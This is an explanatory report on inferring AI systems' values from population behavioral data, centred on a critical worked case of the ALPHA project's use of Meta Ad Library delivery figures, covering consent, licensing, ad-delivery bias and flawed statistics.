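# Consent and context when AI values are inferred from population behavior

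## What it means to take an AI system's values from people's behavior

A large language model is an AI system that learns to write text by training on a large amount of it. People ask these models for facts, but also for advice on questions with no agreed answer, where the replies reflect some values more than others. The company that builds a model has to decide what those values should be. Value sourcing means choosing where those values come from.

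Developers have mostly shaped AI systems' values with documents they write and ratings of answers by people they recruit. Since 2023, some researchers have instead tried behavioral data, which records what people did or saw, such as their clicks, purchases, viewing and the ads they were shown. Companies hold these records on very large populations. A researcher can sort them by age, sex or region, look for what each group seems to care about, and train a model on the result. One aim is pluralistic alignment, which means training or steering a model to reflect the differing values of many groups instead of a single set. Nobody asked the people in the records about their values, and whether a developer may use the records this way depends on facts as well as on ethics and law.

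### How a language model comes to express values

Researchers mostly infer a model's values from its answers. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of a user asking whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Any useful reply favors something, for instance emotional warmth over rigor. Anthropic measured such leanings in 300,000 real conversations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition that is easier to compute. They ask a model questions on a topic such as immigration, have another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and treat the average probabilities of the three stances as the model's value on that topic. Under either definition, a value is a pattern in what the model writes, so researchers can measure it without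 deciding whether the model believes anything.

In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. That text is full of its writers' opinions, so the model may have leanings before anyone tries to give it any. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. The developer usually begins with pairs of an instruction and a good response, and training makes the model more likely to give that response to that instruction. Next, in preference training, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model first learns from many such comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to earn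 high scores.

Bhatia and colleagues studied which stages of this process after pretraining change a model's values. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and asked copies saved during training 550 value-laden questions. Most of the change occurred early in the training on example responses. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task instructions, barely raised its probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

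Preference training usually changed the model's values less. The paper attributes this to the standard data, in which the chosen and rejected answers tend to express similar values. Preference training did change the model when the data set was built to have a clear contrast between the two answers. Even with standard data, one of the three methods compared raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

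Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that wrote the answers in the collection and tended to avoid taking sides. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on WildChat passes that habit on to it, whether or not they want to. The same can happen with behavioral data. A developer who trains a model to predict which advertisement will do well may unintentionally change what it writes about abortion or immigration.

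### Where developers get the values

The most visible source of an AI system's values is a document written by its developer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct that the company wants from its models and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company has revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, in response to users' needs and public feedback since the first version in 2024. The developer is responsible for the content of such a document, and outsiders can read it and object.

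Developers can survey the public directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes where they did not. OpenAI used a survey to revise a written document, and developers often combine sources of values in this way.

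Some developers and researchers recruit people to rate a model's answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to see how a model's behavior depends on whose ratings train it. Chat products can also collect ratings from customers, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. A customer who presses one knows that she is judging the answer, but she may not know that her judgment will train the next model.

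Recruited raters are expensive and few. They also come from a narrow part of the population, and fewer people now respond to surveys, according to *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Adobe researchers that fine-tuned language models on advertisements and data about which demographic groups saw them. Behavioral data appear to avoid these problems. *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs* (Singh, Baths and Shah, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research program, notes that the internet collects likes and comments "by default" and calls the benefit of training on them "essentially free-lunch".

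Their experiment gives some support for the phrase. They trained an image and video model to predict the likes and comments that viewers left on 730,000 items from Reddit and YouTube, and it improved on 46 other tasks, such as recognizing emotions. A control model trained on the same items without the viewers' reactions did about as well as the original model. The gain therefore came from the reactions, which the researchers could collect easily because many people had already supplied them for their own reasons.

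That history makes behavioral data different as a source of values. Companies collected the records to bill an advertiser, recommend a video or measure a campaign, so training a model on them is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the original purpose. The people recorded were also not asked about their values, whereas a rater or survey respondent sees a question, knows roughly what it is about, and can decline to answer. Any value that a researcher infers from someone scrolling past an advertisement is the researcher's interpretation.

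### Putting behavior into the training text

One technical approach treats behavior as more text. *Large Content and Behavior Models* (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models train on messages with the audience's response removed. A model may learn from 600,000 emails sent at the energy company Enron without any record of who opened them or replied. The researchers, most of them at Adobe, add the response to the training data. They describe a YouTube video in words, scene by scene, with the speech, a caption and a figure for how often viewers replayed the scene. They then add the channel, its number of subscribers, the number of views and the likes as a percentage of views. The model trains on these descriptions by filling in missing behavior from the content and missing content from the behavior.

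The data were narrower than the shares, likes, clicks, purchases and retweets mentioned in the abstract. They consisted of views, likes, comments and replay figures for more than 40,000 YouTube videos, like counts for posts by about 10,000 company accounts on Twitter, and click rates for in-house marketing emails, broken down by customer segment. They included no purchases. Anyone assessing a project of this kind should check the list of fields rather than rely on the general description, since a like count for a video and one household's purchase history raise very different questions.

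The best version of the model correctly predicted whether a tweet from after the training period would get many likes or few 77% of the time, against 59% for GPT-3.5, a much larger model. Training on one kind of behavior also improved predictions about another. A version trained on YouTube data and then on 1,000 pairings of an email with a customer segment predicted click rates better than one trained on 350,000 such pairings and no YouTube data. This matters for permission because a record also influences how the model performs on tasks other than the one the developer added it for.

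Khandelwal and colleagues treat a channel's audience as its average follower or viewer, and the model learns what that audience responds to. They do not state what any group values anywhere in this work.

### Working out value systems from choices

The other route makes the values explicit. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people in a society broadly agree on what each value means and differ in how much weight they give it. A value system is then a set of weights. The authors tested the idea on choices between train routes in Switzerland, with three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. Each route r gets a score on each value, and a person's overall score for the route is

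S(r) = w₁ · time(r) + w₂ · cost(r) + w₃ · comfort(r),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1, and a higher score on time or cost means a faster or cheaper route. The probability that the person prefers route r to route q is exp S(r) / (exp S(r) + exp S(q)), so it is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r pulls ahead.

The algorithm divides people into a few groups, each with its own weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members better, and repeats. In data from 388 people who made nine choices each, a single value system fitted 80.7% of the choices, and three fitted 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost only about comfort. About 88 people put time first, and about 38 put cost first.

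Much of this result depends on the researchers' decisions. They chose the three values in advance and wrote the rule for comfort, under which a route is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and more frequent trains. Their quality index, which measures how distinct and well fitted the groups are, was best with two groups, but they preferred three because the fit improved more. A model with no values in it, only a score for each route, fitted 96.4% of the choices. The researchers conclude that people's choices are too complicated to express as weights on a few simple values, and they accept a poorer fit to get an explanation that a person can read.

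Differences in the groups' circumstances may also explain their choices. Business travelers made up 23% of the group that put time first and 9% of the whole sample. The group that put cost first had lower incomes and less access to a car. A traveler whose employer pays for the ticket may choose the fast train without valuing time more than other people do. The paper leaves separating a person's task from their values to future work.

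According to the data set's R Documentation page, *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData*, the survey asked the 388 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical routes rather than recording their actual travel. It was part of a study of tilting trains published in 2003. So in the best-documented case of learning a society's value systems from choices, people had agreed to answer questions about trains, and researchers used their answers for a new purpose some twenty years later. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to sequences of decisions and also trains a policy, a rule for acting, for each group. It tests the method on synthetic societies, so there is still no evidence from real people's everyday behavior.

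### Collecting, inferring and training

These projects can involve three acts that need to be judged separately: collecting data or obtaining it from whoever did, inferring a group's values from it, and training a model on the records or on the inferred values. Khandelwal and colleagues collected data and trained a model but did not infer values. The 2025 train study inferred value systems from data that others had collected, but no AI system then acted on those values. ALPHA involves all three acts.

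Permission to record people's behavior does not by itself cover inferring their values from it or training a model on the result. A shopper who lets a store keep her purchases on file so that she can return goods has not agreed that the store, or a researcher who receives the file, may draw conclusions about what people of her age or religion believe. The inference can be wrong or unwelcome even if nobody trains a model on it. It also rests on the assumption that preferences are concrete expressions of values, which Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds behind most widely used AI systems. Training a model also affects people who appear nowhere in the records, both the model's users and members of the group whom it may describe or imitate. A group might accept a published finding about its tastes and still object to a chatbot that speaks on its behalf.

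A researcher who collects public counts of likes may meet few objections, but a model that learns from those counts may still end up with values that nobody chose or examined.

The checks on a project have a natural order because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. An assessor starts with what the records contain, who produced them and why. The next question is whether the records show what a group values. If they do not, no permission can make them a sound source of values. If they do, the assessor asks whether a survey would work as well, since a developer who could ask people directly has less reason to infer their values. The assessor then compares the new use with the norms under which the data arose, and decides whether that use needs consent and whether anyone could obtain it. The next checks cover the harm that the inferences may do to individuals and groups, and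 then the legal limits. The last two questions are what the finished model may do with the values and who, if anyone, is entitled to give permission on the group's behalf.

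## A worked case: models trained on who was shown 1.5 million Meta advertisements

ALPHA's data come from Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook, Instagram and the company's other services. Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept 1,474,367 ads from 122,636 advertisers after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. Each record includes the ad, its dates, its cost and a breakdown of its audience by age, gender and US state. The researchers used the breakdown to infer which groups each ad interested most, turned these inferences into more than 50 million training examples, and fine-tuned Llama models on them. They then tested whether the models' answers had moved closer to people's answers in opinion surveys.

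### What the Ad Library is for and which ads it describes

Meta, then named Facebook, opened the library in May 2018 so that outsiders could inspect political advertising. In *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, Leathern (2018) announced that US ads on elections and political issues would carry a "Paid for by" label linked to an archive, where anyone could look up an ad's budget and the age, location and gender of the people who saw it. Leathern, a Facebook product director, expected this to make advertisers and Facebook more accountable and to help prevent interference in elections. Later that year, in *Making Advertising Transparent*, Kulkarni and Schiff invited voters, experts and political observers to look for trends in the archive. Research was therefore an intended use from early on. However, the examples they gave concerned candidates' campaigns and politics, and neither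 announcement mentioned training AI systems.

The library now covers every ad running on Meta's services, but it gives audience figures for only some. According to Meta's developer reference page, *Archived Ad*, audiences for US ads are broken down by age, gender and region only if the ads are about social issues, elections or politics. ALPHA needs those figures, so its ads must come from that group. The final paper, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, describes the source only as ads displayed on Meta's platforms. *Align Via Actions*, an earlier preprint of the same work by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, does mention that the library gives access to ads on social issues.

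Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* defines the class broadly. It includes any ad about a social issue in the place where the ad runs, so ordinary companies' ads can qualify. The training samples printed in the preprint include Nissan matching donations to national parks, the delivery company DoorDash raising money against hunger, and the bank Goldman Sachs promoting investment in Black women. They also include a lease offer for a 2021 Nissan Sentra, so the data must contain some purely commercial ads. Still, the data mostly records whom companies and campaigners reached with messages on public questions. Such records are closer to people's opinions than shopping data would be, and more sensitive.

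Meta keeps such ads in its library for seven years and began removing the first of them in May 2025. One ad printed as a sample ran in May 2019 and should already be gone, so nobody can now check the oldest part of ALPHA's data against the original.

### From ad delivery to inferred interest

Meta's figures describe ad delivery. For each ad, Meta gives the percentage of the accounts reached that fall into each age and gender group and each region. It also gives a range for the number of impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. None of the fields contains likes, shares, comments or clicks, so the data don't distinguish a person who scrolled past an ad from one who shared it with friends.

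The AAAI paper nevertheless describes its training signals as "likes, shares, and comments". The preprint was more accurate in places. In the preprint, Meta's data show which group "viewed the ad more", but in the AAAI version of the same sentence, the group "engaged with the ad more", although the number of ads is identical. The 1.5 million ads that give ALPHA its scale came without likes. Some likes may have entered the training through data the researchers added from the earlier project by Khandelwal and colleagues, which included likes on YouTube videos.

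Large groups receive more impressions simply because they are large, so the researchers adjusted delivery with the 2020 census. They do not print a formula, but the simplest version of what they describe is

ratio for group g = (g's share of the ad's delivery) / (g's share of the population).

A ratio of 1 means that the ad reached the group in proportion to its size. In the sample ad, for Adobe Illustrator, California received 16% of impressions. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 39,538,223 people in California out of 331,449,281 in the country, or 11.9%. The ratio is 16 / 11.9, or about 1.34, so California received about 34% more impressions than it would have in proportion to its population. After the adjustment, California still ranked high, and smaller states such as Utah and Oregon moved up. Women aged 18 to 24 rose above women aged 25 to 34, who had received about as many impressions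 but are a larger group.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues name three causes of uneven ad delivery: population size, the audience's interests and the advertiser's targeting. Their adjustment removes the first but leaves the other two mixed together, so the ratio can't support their claim that the adjustment reveals "which groups are genuinely more interested". If Adobe paid to reach people in Los Angeles, California's ratio would be high even if nobody there cared for the ad. Meta gives approved researchers access to a separate dataset of advertisers' targeting choices, but the ALPHA team does not report using it.

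The ratio also depends on whether the baseline is census residents or Meta accounts. If Californians held 14% of Meta's US accounts, to take an invented figure, the ratio would fall from 1.34 to 1.14 with no change in anyone's behavior.

Small audiences add noise. Suppose an ad reached 900 accounts. Vermont has roughly 0.2% of the population, so proportional delivery would mean about 1.8 accounts there. If the ad happened to reach four, Vermont's ratio would be 2.2, well above California's. The filters the team describes remove duplicates and incomplete ads but set no minimum audience. Ranking the groups also hides how close their ratios were, since 1.02 ranks above 1.01 just as 3 ranks above 1.

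The records include minors. The preprint's chart of age groups begins with girls and boys aged 13 to 17, although Meta's current documentation lists only groups from 18 upward. The AAAI paper does not mention the minors, though their inclusion matters for assessing consent.

### The four training tasks

The rankings became questions with known answers. The preprint gives the number of examples for each task, 58.5 million in all.

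| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ad generation | Advertiser, keywords, dates, budget and a target group | The text of the ad | 4.1 million |
| Target audience prediction | An ad with its advertiser, dates and budget | The age group, gender or states where it did best | 5.0 million |
| Transcreation | An ad that did well with one group, and the name of another group | A similar ad by the same advertiser that did well with the other group | 20.2 million |
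| Transsuasion | An ad that did less well | A similar ad by the same advertiser with higher delivery or a larger budget | 29.2 million |

Most of these examples are pairs of ads, which is how 1.5 million ads became more than 50 million examples. The larger number doesn't measure how many people or separate observations the data contain. In about four-fifths of the examples for the first two tasks, the budget or the number of impressions varies while the audience stays fixed.

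In one of the printed samples, the model is given a DoorDash ad for a sushi restaurant in Miami, told that it does not perform well with people aged 25 to 34, and asked to rewrite it to suit that group's "preferences and cultural nuances". The correct answer is nearly the same ad for a restaurant in San Francisco. The change of city has no evident connection to this age group's preferences, but the model is trained on it as an example of them. The same two Nissan ads about national parks appear in two other samples, in one as the versions for people aged 35 to 44 and 55 to 64, and in the other as the versions with fewer and more views.

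The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They made one pass through the data with each model. They also added ShareGPT, a collection of chats with an AI system, so that the models could still hold a conversation.

Predicting the audience of an ad they have not seen is a direct test of what the models learned. In the preprint, the 13-billion-parameter model predicted the right gender 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the right age group 24% of the time, where guessing would give 14%. The original model scored 45% and 21%. Training made predictions of the audience's state less accurate. Accuracy fell from 11.0% to 5.9% for the smallest model and from 10.5% to 5.9% for the largest, where guessing would give 2%. The AAAI paper's summary of the training tasks, that its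 models "outperform strong baselines", is wrong for state prediction.

### How the researchers measured agreement with the public

The main test was OpinionQA-XL, which the team built from 14,554 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. The test extends an earlier benchmark, OpinionQA, and uses the same two measures.

Representativeness is how closely a model's answers match those of the US public when the prompt names no group. For each question, the researchers compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the percentages of people who chose them:

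score = 1 − WD / (N − 1).

N is the number of possible answers. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. The final figure is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

Suppose 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of the public choose the four answers from "very optimistic" to "very pessimistic", and a model gives them 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The distance is 0.4, so the model scores 1 − 0.4/3, or 86.7 out of 100, even though it leans pessimistic and the public leans optimistic. A model that gave every answer 25% would score 90. So a score of 86 does not mean the model is right 86% of the time, and a model can gain points just by spreading its answers more evenly.

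Steerability is how closely the model's answers match a group's when the prompt tells it to answer as a member of that group, such as a college graduate. The calculation is the same, with the group's answers in place of the public's, and it uses the best result from three wordings of the instruction.

| Model | Representativeness, original chat model | Representativeness, ALPHA | Steerability, original chat model | Steerability, ALPHA |
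|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 83.61 | 85.15 | 79.09 | 81.95 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 83.93 | 85.16 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 81.18 | 85.76 | 81.11 | 83.54 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 85.08 | 86.65 | 82.40 | 83.23 |

Every reported score on this benchmark rose. The 70-billion-parameter model's representativeness rose slightly, from 85.08 to 86.65. On a question with four answers, that corresponds to moving about 5 in every 100 responses one step along the scale. The model that started lowest gained the most. ALPHA's largest model also scored higher than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, which scored 83.27.

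The researchers also tested the models on other surveys. For the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972, they told the models to answer as people from a particular year. The 70-billion-parameter model's steerability rose from 77.18 to 81.30. On surveys from March to August 2023, which postdate the original models' training data, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 1.75 points and the 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.24.

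These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the audience figures. ALPHA's main results lack a control like the one Singh and colleagues used, which here would be a model trained on the same ads with the audience figures removed or shuffled. Some of the gain could therefore come from the ads' text, the added data, or practice in following the prompts.

In the paper's breakdown by task, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 84.82 on representativeness after training on just 50,000 transsuasion examples. It improved about four-fifths as much as it did with the whole dataset, using less than a thousandth of the examples. A developer who wanted only this benefit might therefore need far fewer records.

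### Errors in the published numbers

The AAAI paper's text and results table disagree in several places. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions from many countries, the 13-billion-parameter ALPHA model scores 85.61 against the original model's 83.75 in the text, but 87.31 against 84.03 in the table. On CultureNLI, which tests judgments about social norms in the United States and India, the scores are 91.88 against 89.14 in the text, but the table lists 62.26 against 60.08 for the United States and 66.44 against 61.73 for India. ALPHA scores higher in each of these comparisons, but the size of its advantage differs between the text and the table.

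Other errors affect the claims themselves. The text says the smallest model gains 2.25 points in representativeness, but the reported scores differ by 1.54. It also says the 70-billion-parameter model scores highest on OpinionQA-XL, but the 13-billion model has the best steerability. The table's caption says the three larger models improve on all benchmarks. However, the 8-billion model's scores on CultureBank, a test built from descriptions of customs on TikTok and Reddit, are identical before and after training, and the other two lose about a tenth of a point on the TikTok half.

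The versions also give different dates for the last survey in OpinionQA-XL. The preprint gives November 2022 and the AAAI paper gives August 2023, yet both count 14,554 questions from 119 surveys. The date matters because the test on new surveys needs data from after March 2023. An assessor should ask the team for the underlying results before relying on any difference of a point or two.

### The authors' case for the method

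The pool of paid raters is too narrow, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues start from the effect this has on models. Many raters are young, liberal, educated and not religious, so models tend to express the views of people like them. The researchers want models to reflect people whom raters do not represent, and Meta's audience is far broader than any pool of raters. They also point to the size of their dataset, which has 50 million examples, while CultureBank, a dataset made for the same purpose, has 23,000.

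They also argue that behavioral data stay current. Opinions on matters such as same-sex marriage change, and a developer who relies on raters must pay for new ratings each time, whereas behavioral data require no paid raters. Surveys are no easy substitute because fewer people now answer them. According to the preprint, Pew's response rates fell from 43% in the 1990s to below 4% in 2024. To support inferring opinions from behavior, the team cites psychological research and a correlation it found between the ads delivered to different groups and those groups' survey answers.

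Although the audience was large, the data identify groups only by age, gender and place, not by religion, income, education or party. Even so, the researchers report that the models also improved at answering for groups defined by traits such as income, education and politics. They attribute this to related groups holding related opinions, which lets a model learn about one group from another.

The researchers trained models on ads from three of the four US regions, leaving out the fourth. Without the West, average representativeness fell from 85.3 to 80.7, and it fell about as much for the three regions still in the data as for the West. The model does not seem to store each region's views separately. If so, removing the data of a group that objects would not stop the model from answering on that group's behalf, and would change how it answers for everyone else.

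### The ethics statement, Meta's terms and the license

In the preprint's ethics section, Bhattacharyya and colleagues state that the data contain no personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses or contact details, and that they followed Meta's terms for using the data in research. They promise an acceptable use policy that forbids spam, deceptive content, and political campaigning and lobbying. They planned to release the data in phases to people who asked, and to record every request to prevent misuse such as defaming a brand. They also planned a larger set of 500 million ads from more than 50 countries.

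These limits are sensible for a dataset that teaches models to write persuasive ads for chosen groups. The ban on campaigning is especially apt because the ads come from Meta's category for social issues, elections and politics. The statement is correct that Meta publishes aggregate data, which gives percentages for groups and no individual records. But it treats privacy only as a matter of names and contact details. It does not discuss whether people who saw the ads would accept this use of the data, or whether a group has any stake in what a model learns about it.

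It is hard to tell from outside whether the project followed Meta's terms. The preprint lists Meta's advertising API, an interface through which programs request data, as a source. Meta's current terms for such interfaces forbid selling or licensing the data, or using it for purposes that Meta's developer documents don't permit. The terms also cover data aggregated or derived from the original. They allow sharing less sensitive data with third parties, but only under a contract that binds the recipient to the same rules. The exceptions in Meta's *Platform Terms* are for things like customer messages and shop orders, and do not include the Ad Library.

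Meta also requires anyone who downloads an ad's text or images to do so "for analysis", but its page does not define the word. Studying how advertisers address different groups is clearly analysis, and one could argue that training a model to measure opinion is too. The argument is weaker for a model that writes new ads. The team accessed the library in March 2024, and Meta may have changed its terms since, so an assessor would need the version in force at the time and, ideally, a written answer from Meta on what counts as analysis.

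The project page's terms for the data differ from the preprint's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues release the annotations and video links there under the MIT License, an open-source license that lets anyone use, change, share and sell the material. The ads' videos and captions stay under the library's terms. The page mentions no acceptable use policy or request procedure, and it recommends the data for generating ads and selecting audiences as well as for aligning models with public opinion. If the annotations include audience figures obtained through Meta's interface, the team may have had no right to license them this way.

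The AAAI version has no ethics statement, and the assurances about personal information, Meta's terms and forbidden uses are gone. A campaign consultant who read only the published paper and the project page would find nothing that prohibits using the data to write political ads for women over 65 in Ohio.

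## Testing whether behavioral records show what a group values

A researcher who misreads people's behavior attributes values to them that they don't hold. A model trained on the mistake can then repeat it to every user who asks what, say, older women in Texas think. Those women are unlikely to correct it, since nobody consulted them and they don't know the inference exists. The main argument for these projects, that they represent groups that raters and surveys miss, also depends on the inferences being right.

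### The case for inferring values from behavior

The oldest argument for inferring values from behavior comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists study what people choose instead of speculating about their feelings. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys tea, the purchase reveals a preference for tea. Choices can be better evidence than survey answers because choosing usually means giving something up, while people can answer a survey without giving anything up and sometimes say what sounds respectable. Someone who pays extra for renewable electricity has given better evidence of caring about the climate than someone who only claims to care.

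ALPHA's researchers, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, cite 1981 work in psychology by Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna on the consistency of attitudes and behavior, and a 1974 study of voting by Stanley Kelley and Thad Mirer. They argue that someone who frequently engages with environmental content probably holds pro-environmental views. That is a reasonable inference from one person's repeated, voluntary actions.

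The research they cite supports a narrower claim. Fazio and Zanna found that attitudes predict behavior better when people have formed them through direct experience. Kelley and Mirer predicted people's votes from what they had told interviewers about the parties and candidates. ALPHA works in the opposite direction, inferring opinions from behavior to avoid the need for interviews. That inference is harder because many different attitudes can lead to the same act.

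In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to Samuelson's approach, arguing that an observer can't tell from a choice alone why someone made it. Two people might make identical donations to a campaign against torture, one because the thought of torture upsets her, which Sen called sympathy, and the other because he believes torture is wrong even though his own mood is unaffected, which Sen called commitment. In a later example of Sen's, a guest declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. These choices look inconsistent unless the observer knows that taking the last apple is considered rude.

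To learn people's values, a researcher needs to know why they made a choice, as the business travelers in the Swiss train study illustrate. Ad delivery is even weaker evidence, because Samuelson's method requires a choice among known options, and Facebook users do not choose which ads they see. Advertisers and Meta made most of the choices in ALPHA's records.

### How much of an ad's audience is the platform's guess

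Advertisers' targeting is one reason why an ad may reach some groups more than others, and the platform's own predictions are another. Whenever Meta has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

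The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta generally sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. Users Meta expects to click are therefore more likely to see the ad and so appear in the delivery record.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether this process could produce uneven audiences on its own. They ran ads that differed only in content, with the same timing, budget and targeting, which included adults of every gender. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, while a cosmetics ad's audience was more than 90% female.

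The difference was present from the start, so users' reactions could not easily explain it. The researchers also swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender balance of the audiences had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

Another experiment ruled out users' reactions to the images as an explanation. The team took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but Facebook's software could still read the image data. Facebook delivered the invisible pictures to much the same audiences as the visible ones. When all US adults were eligible, the audience was about 58% male for the masculine set and about 44% male for the feminine set.

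ALPHA's adjustment would count this result as a difference in taste. If men are half the population, their ratio is 0.58 / 0.50 = 1.16 for one set of white squares and 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88 for the other. The method would so rank men first for the first set and women first for the second, and a model would train on those rankings as examples of what each gender prefers.

Some of the platform's guesses are probably right. Facebook showed an ad for country albums to an audience that was 80% white and an ad for hip-hop albums to one that was 13% white, and Ali and colleagues accept that this may reflect real differences in taste. But a delivery record does not show whether the people who saw an ad responded as the platform guessed they would. If the guess was a stereotype, the model learns the stereotype as though it were the group's own behavior.

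Prices also affect who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues changed only the daily budget, the audience ranged from more than 55% male on the lowest budgets to less than 45% male on the highest. They attribute this to other advertisers competing more for women's attention, which makes women more expensive to reach. The same ad can therefore appear to interest men more when its budget is small.

Audits since 2019 have found that uneven delivery persists, though its size varies. Imana and colleagues ran six ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance to audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. They measured the smallest share of an ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for its delivery to match the eligible audience. This share exceeded 10% for race in all 18 tests and was below 5% for gender in 15 of 18. The researchers chose ads they expected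 to be delivered unevenly, so these figures are not averages for all Meta ads.

Meta's system for correcting such imbalances brought the figure for race below 10% in every test. However, Meta built it for housing ads under a legal settlement and has extended it only to job and credit ads, so it would not have corrected most of ALPHA's ads. ALPHA's data contain no field for race, but states differ in racial makeup, so Meta's guesses about race can show up in the data as a state's interests.

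The advertiser's instructions to the platform can change which group appears more interested. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a US state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps small businesses. The agency ran two campaigns with the same ads, search keywords and budget, and no targeting by gender. In one, it asked Google to maximize clicks, and over 31 weeks 55% of the impressions with a known gender went to users Google had labeled male. In the other, it asked Google to maximize further clicks within the website, and the male share was 48.6%. Someone who treated ad delivery as a measure of interest would conclude from the first campaign that men care more about starting a business, and from the second that women do.

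Corpus and Koenecke list three main causes of uneven delivery: the platform's predictions, competition for certain users, and real differences in how often groups engage. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, so real interest may explain part of the result. But the researchers were working from outside Google and could not separate the causes.

No audit gives a single figure for how much of a delivery record reflects the platform's predictions. In the experiment with invisible pictures, those predictions explained nearly all of the difference between the two audiences. In the tests on balanced audiences, prediction and competition together shifted at least a tenth of impressions between racial groups, but often less than a twentieth between genders. An assessor who has only delivery figures cannot rule out that the platform and the advertiser caused the entire gap between two groups.

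### ALPHA's correlations between ads and opinions

ALPHA offers direct evidence that ad delivery follows opinion. For each pair of groups, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how similar the groups' ad delivery was and how similar their answers to Pew surveys were, then correlated the two measures across the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that similarity in ads rises exactly in line with similarity in opinions, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

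The AAAI paper reports a correlation of 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude from the regional correlation that behavior and opinion data show "substantial substitutability". The preprint reports 0.83 for regions, based on the same number of ads. The AAAI paper does not explain the change.

A correlation means little without the number of pairs behind it, which neither paper's account of the analysis gives. The preprint's method refers to all pairs of states, but its chart of similarity in opinions covers regions, of which it uses four elsewhere. Four regions make only six pairs. The usual way to find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n pairs is to convert it to

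z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3). For r = 0.87 and n = 6, z is 1.33 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.20 to 2.46, which converts back to correlations from about 0.20 to 0.99. The preprint's 0.83 has an interval from 0.06 to 0.98. If there were six pairs, the data are compatible with almost any positive relationship.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Each region belongs to three of the six pairs, so if the Northeast is unusual, half the pairs look dissimilar. A permutation test avoids this assumption. The researcher shuffles the region labels on one of the two measures and counts how often the shuffled data produce a correlation as high as the real one. Four labels have only 24 orders, so even a perfect match could not give a p-value below 1/24, or about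 0.04. With all 50 states, there would be 1,225 pairs, and the formula would give an interval from 0.86 to 0.88. That interval would also be too narrow, because each state would appear in 49 pairs.

The preprint's chart for age and gender has 14 groups, two of them aged 13 to 17, but Pew's main survey panel includes only adults. The 12 adult groups would make 66 pairs, which would give the age and gender figure an interval of about 0.48 to 0.77 if the pairs were independent. Pew's public files also tend to use wider age bands than Meta, such as 18 to 29 rather than 18 to 24, and the preprint does not explain how the team matched them.

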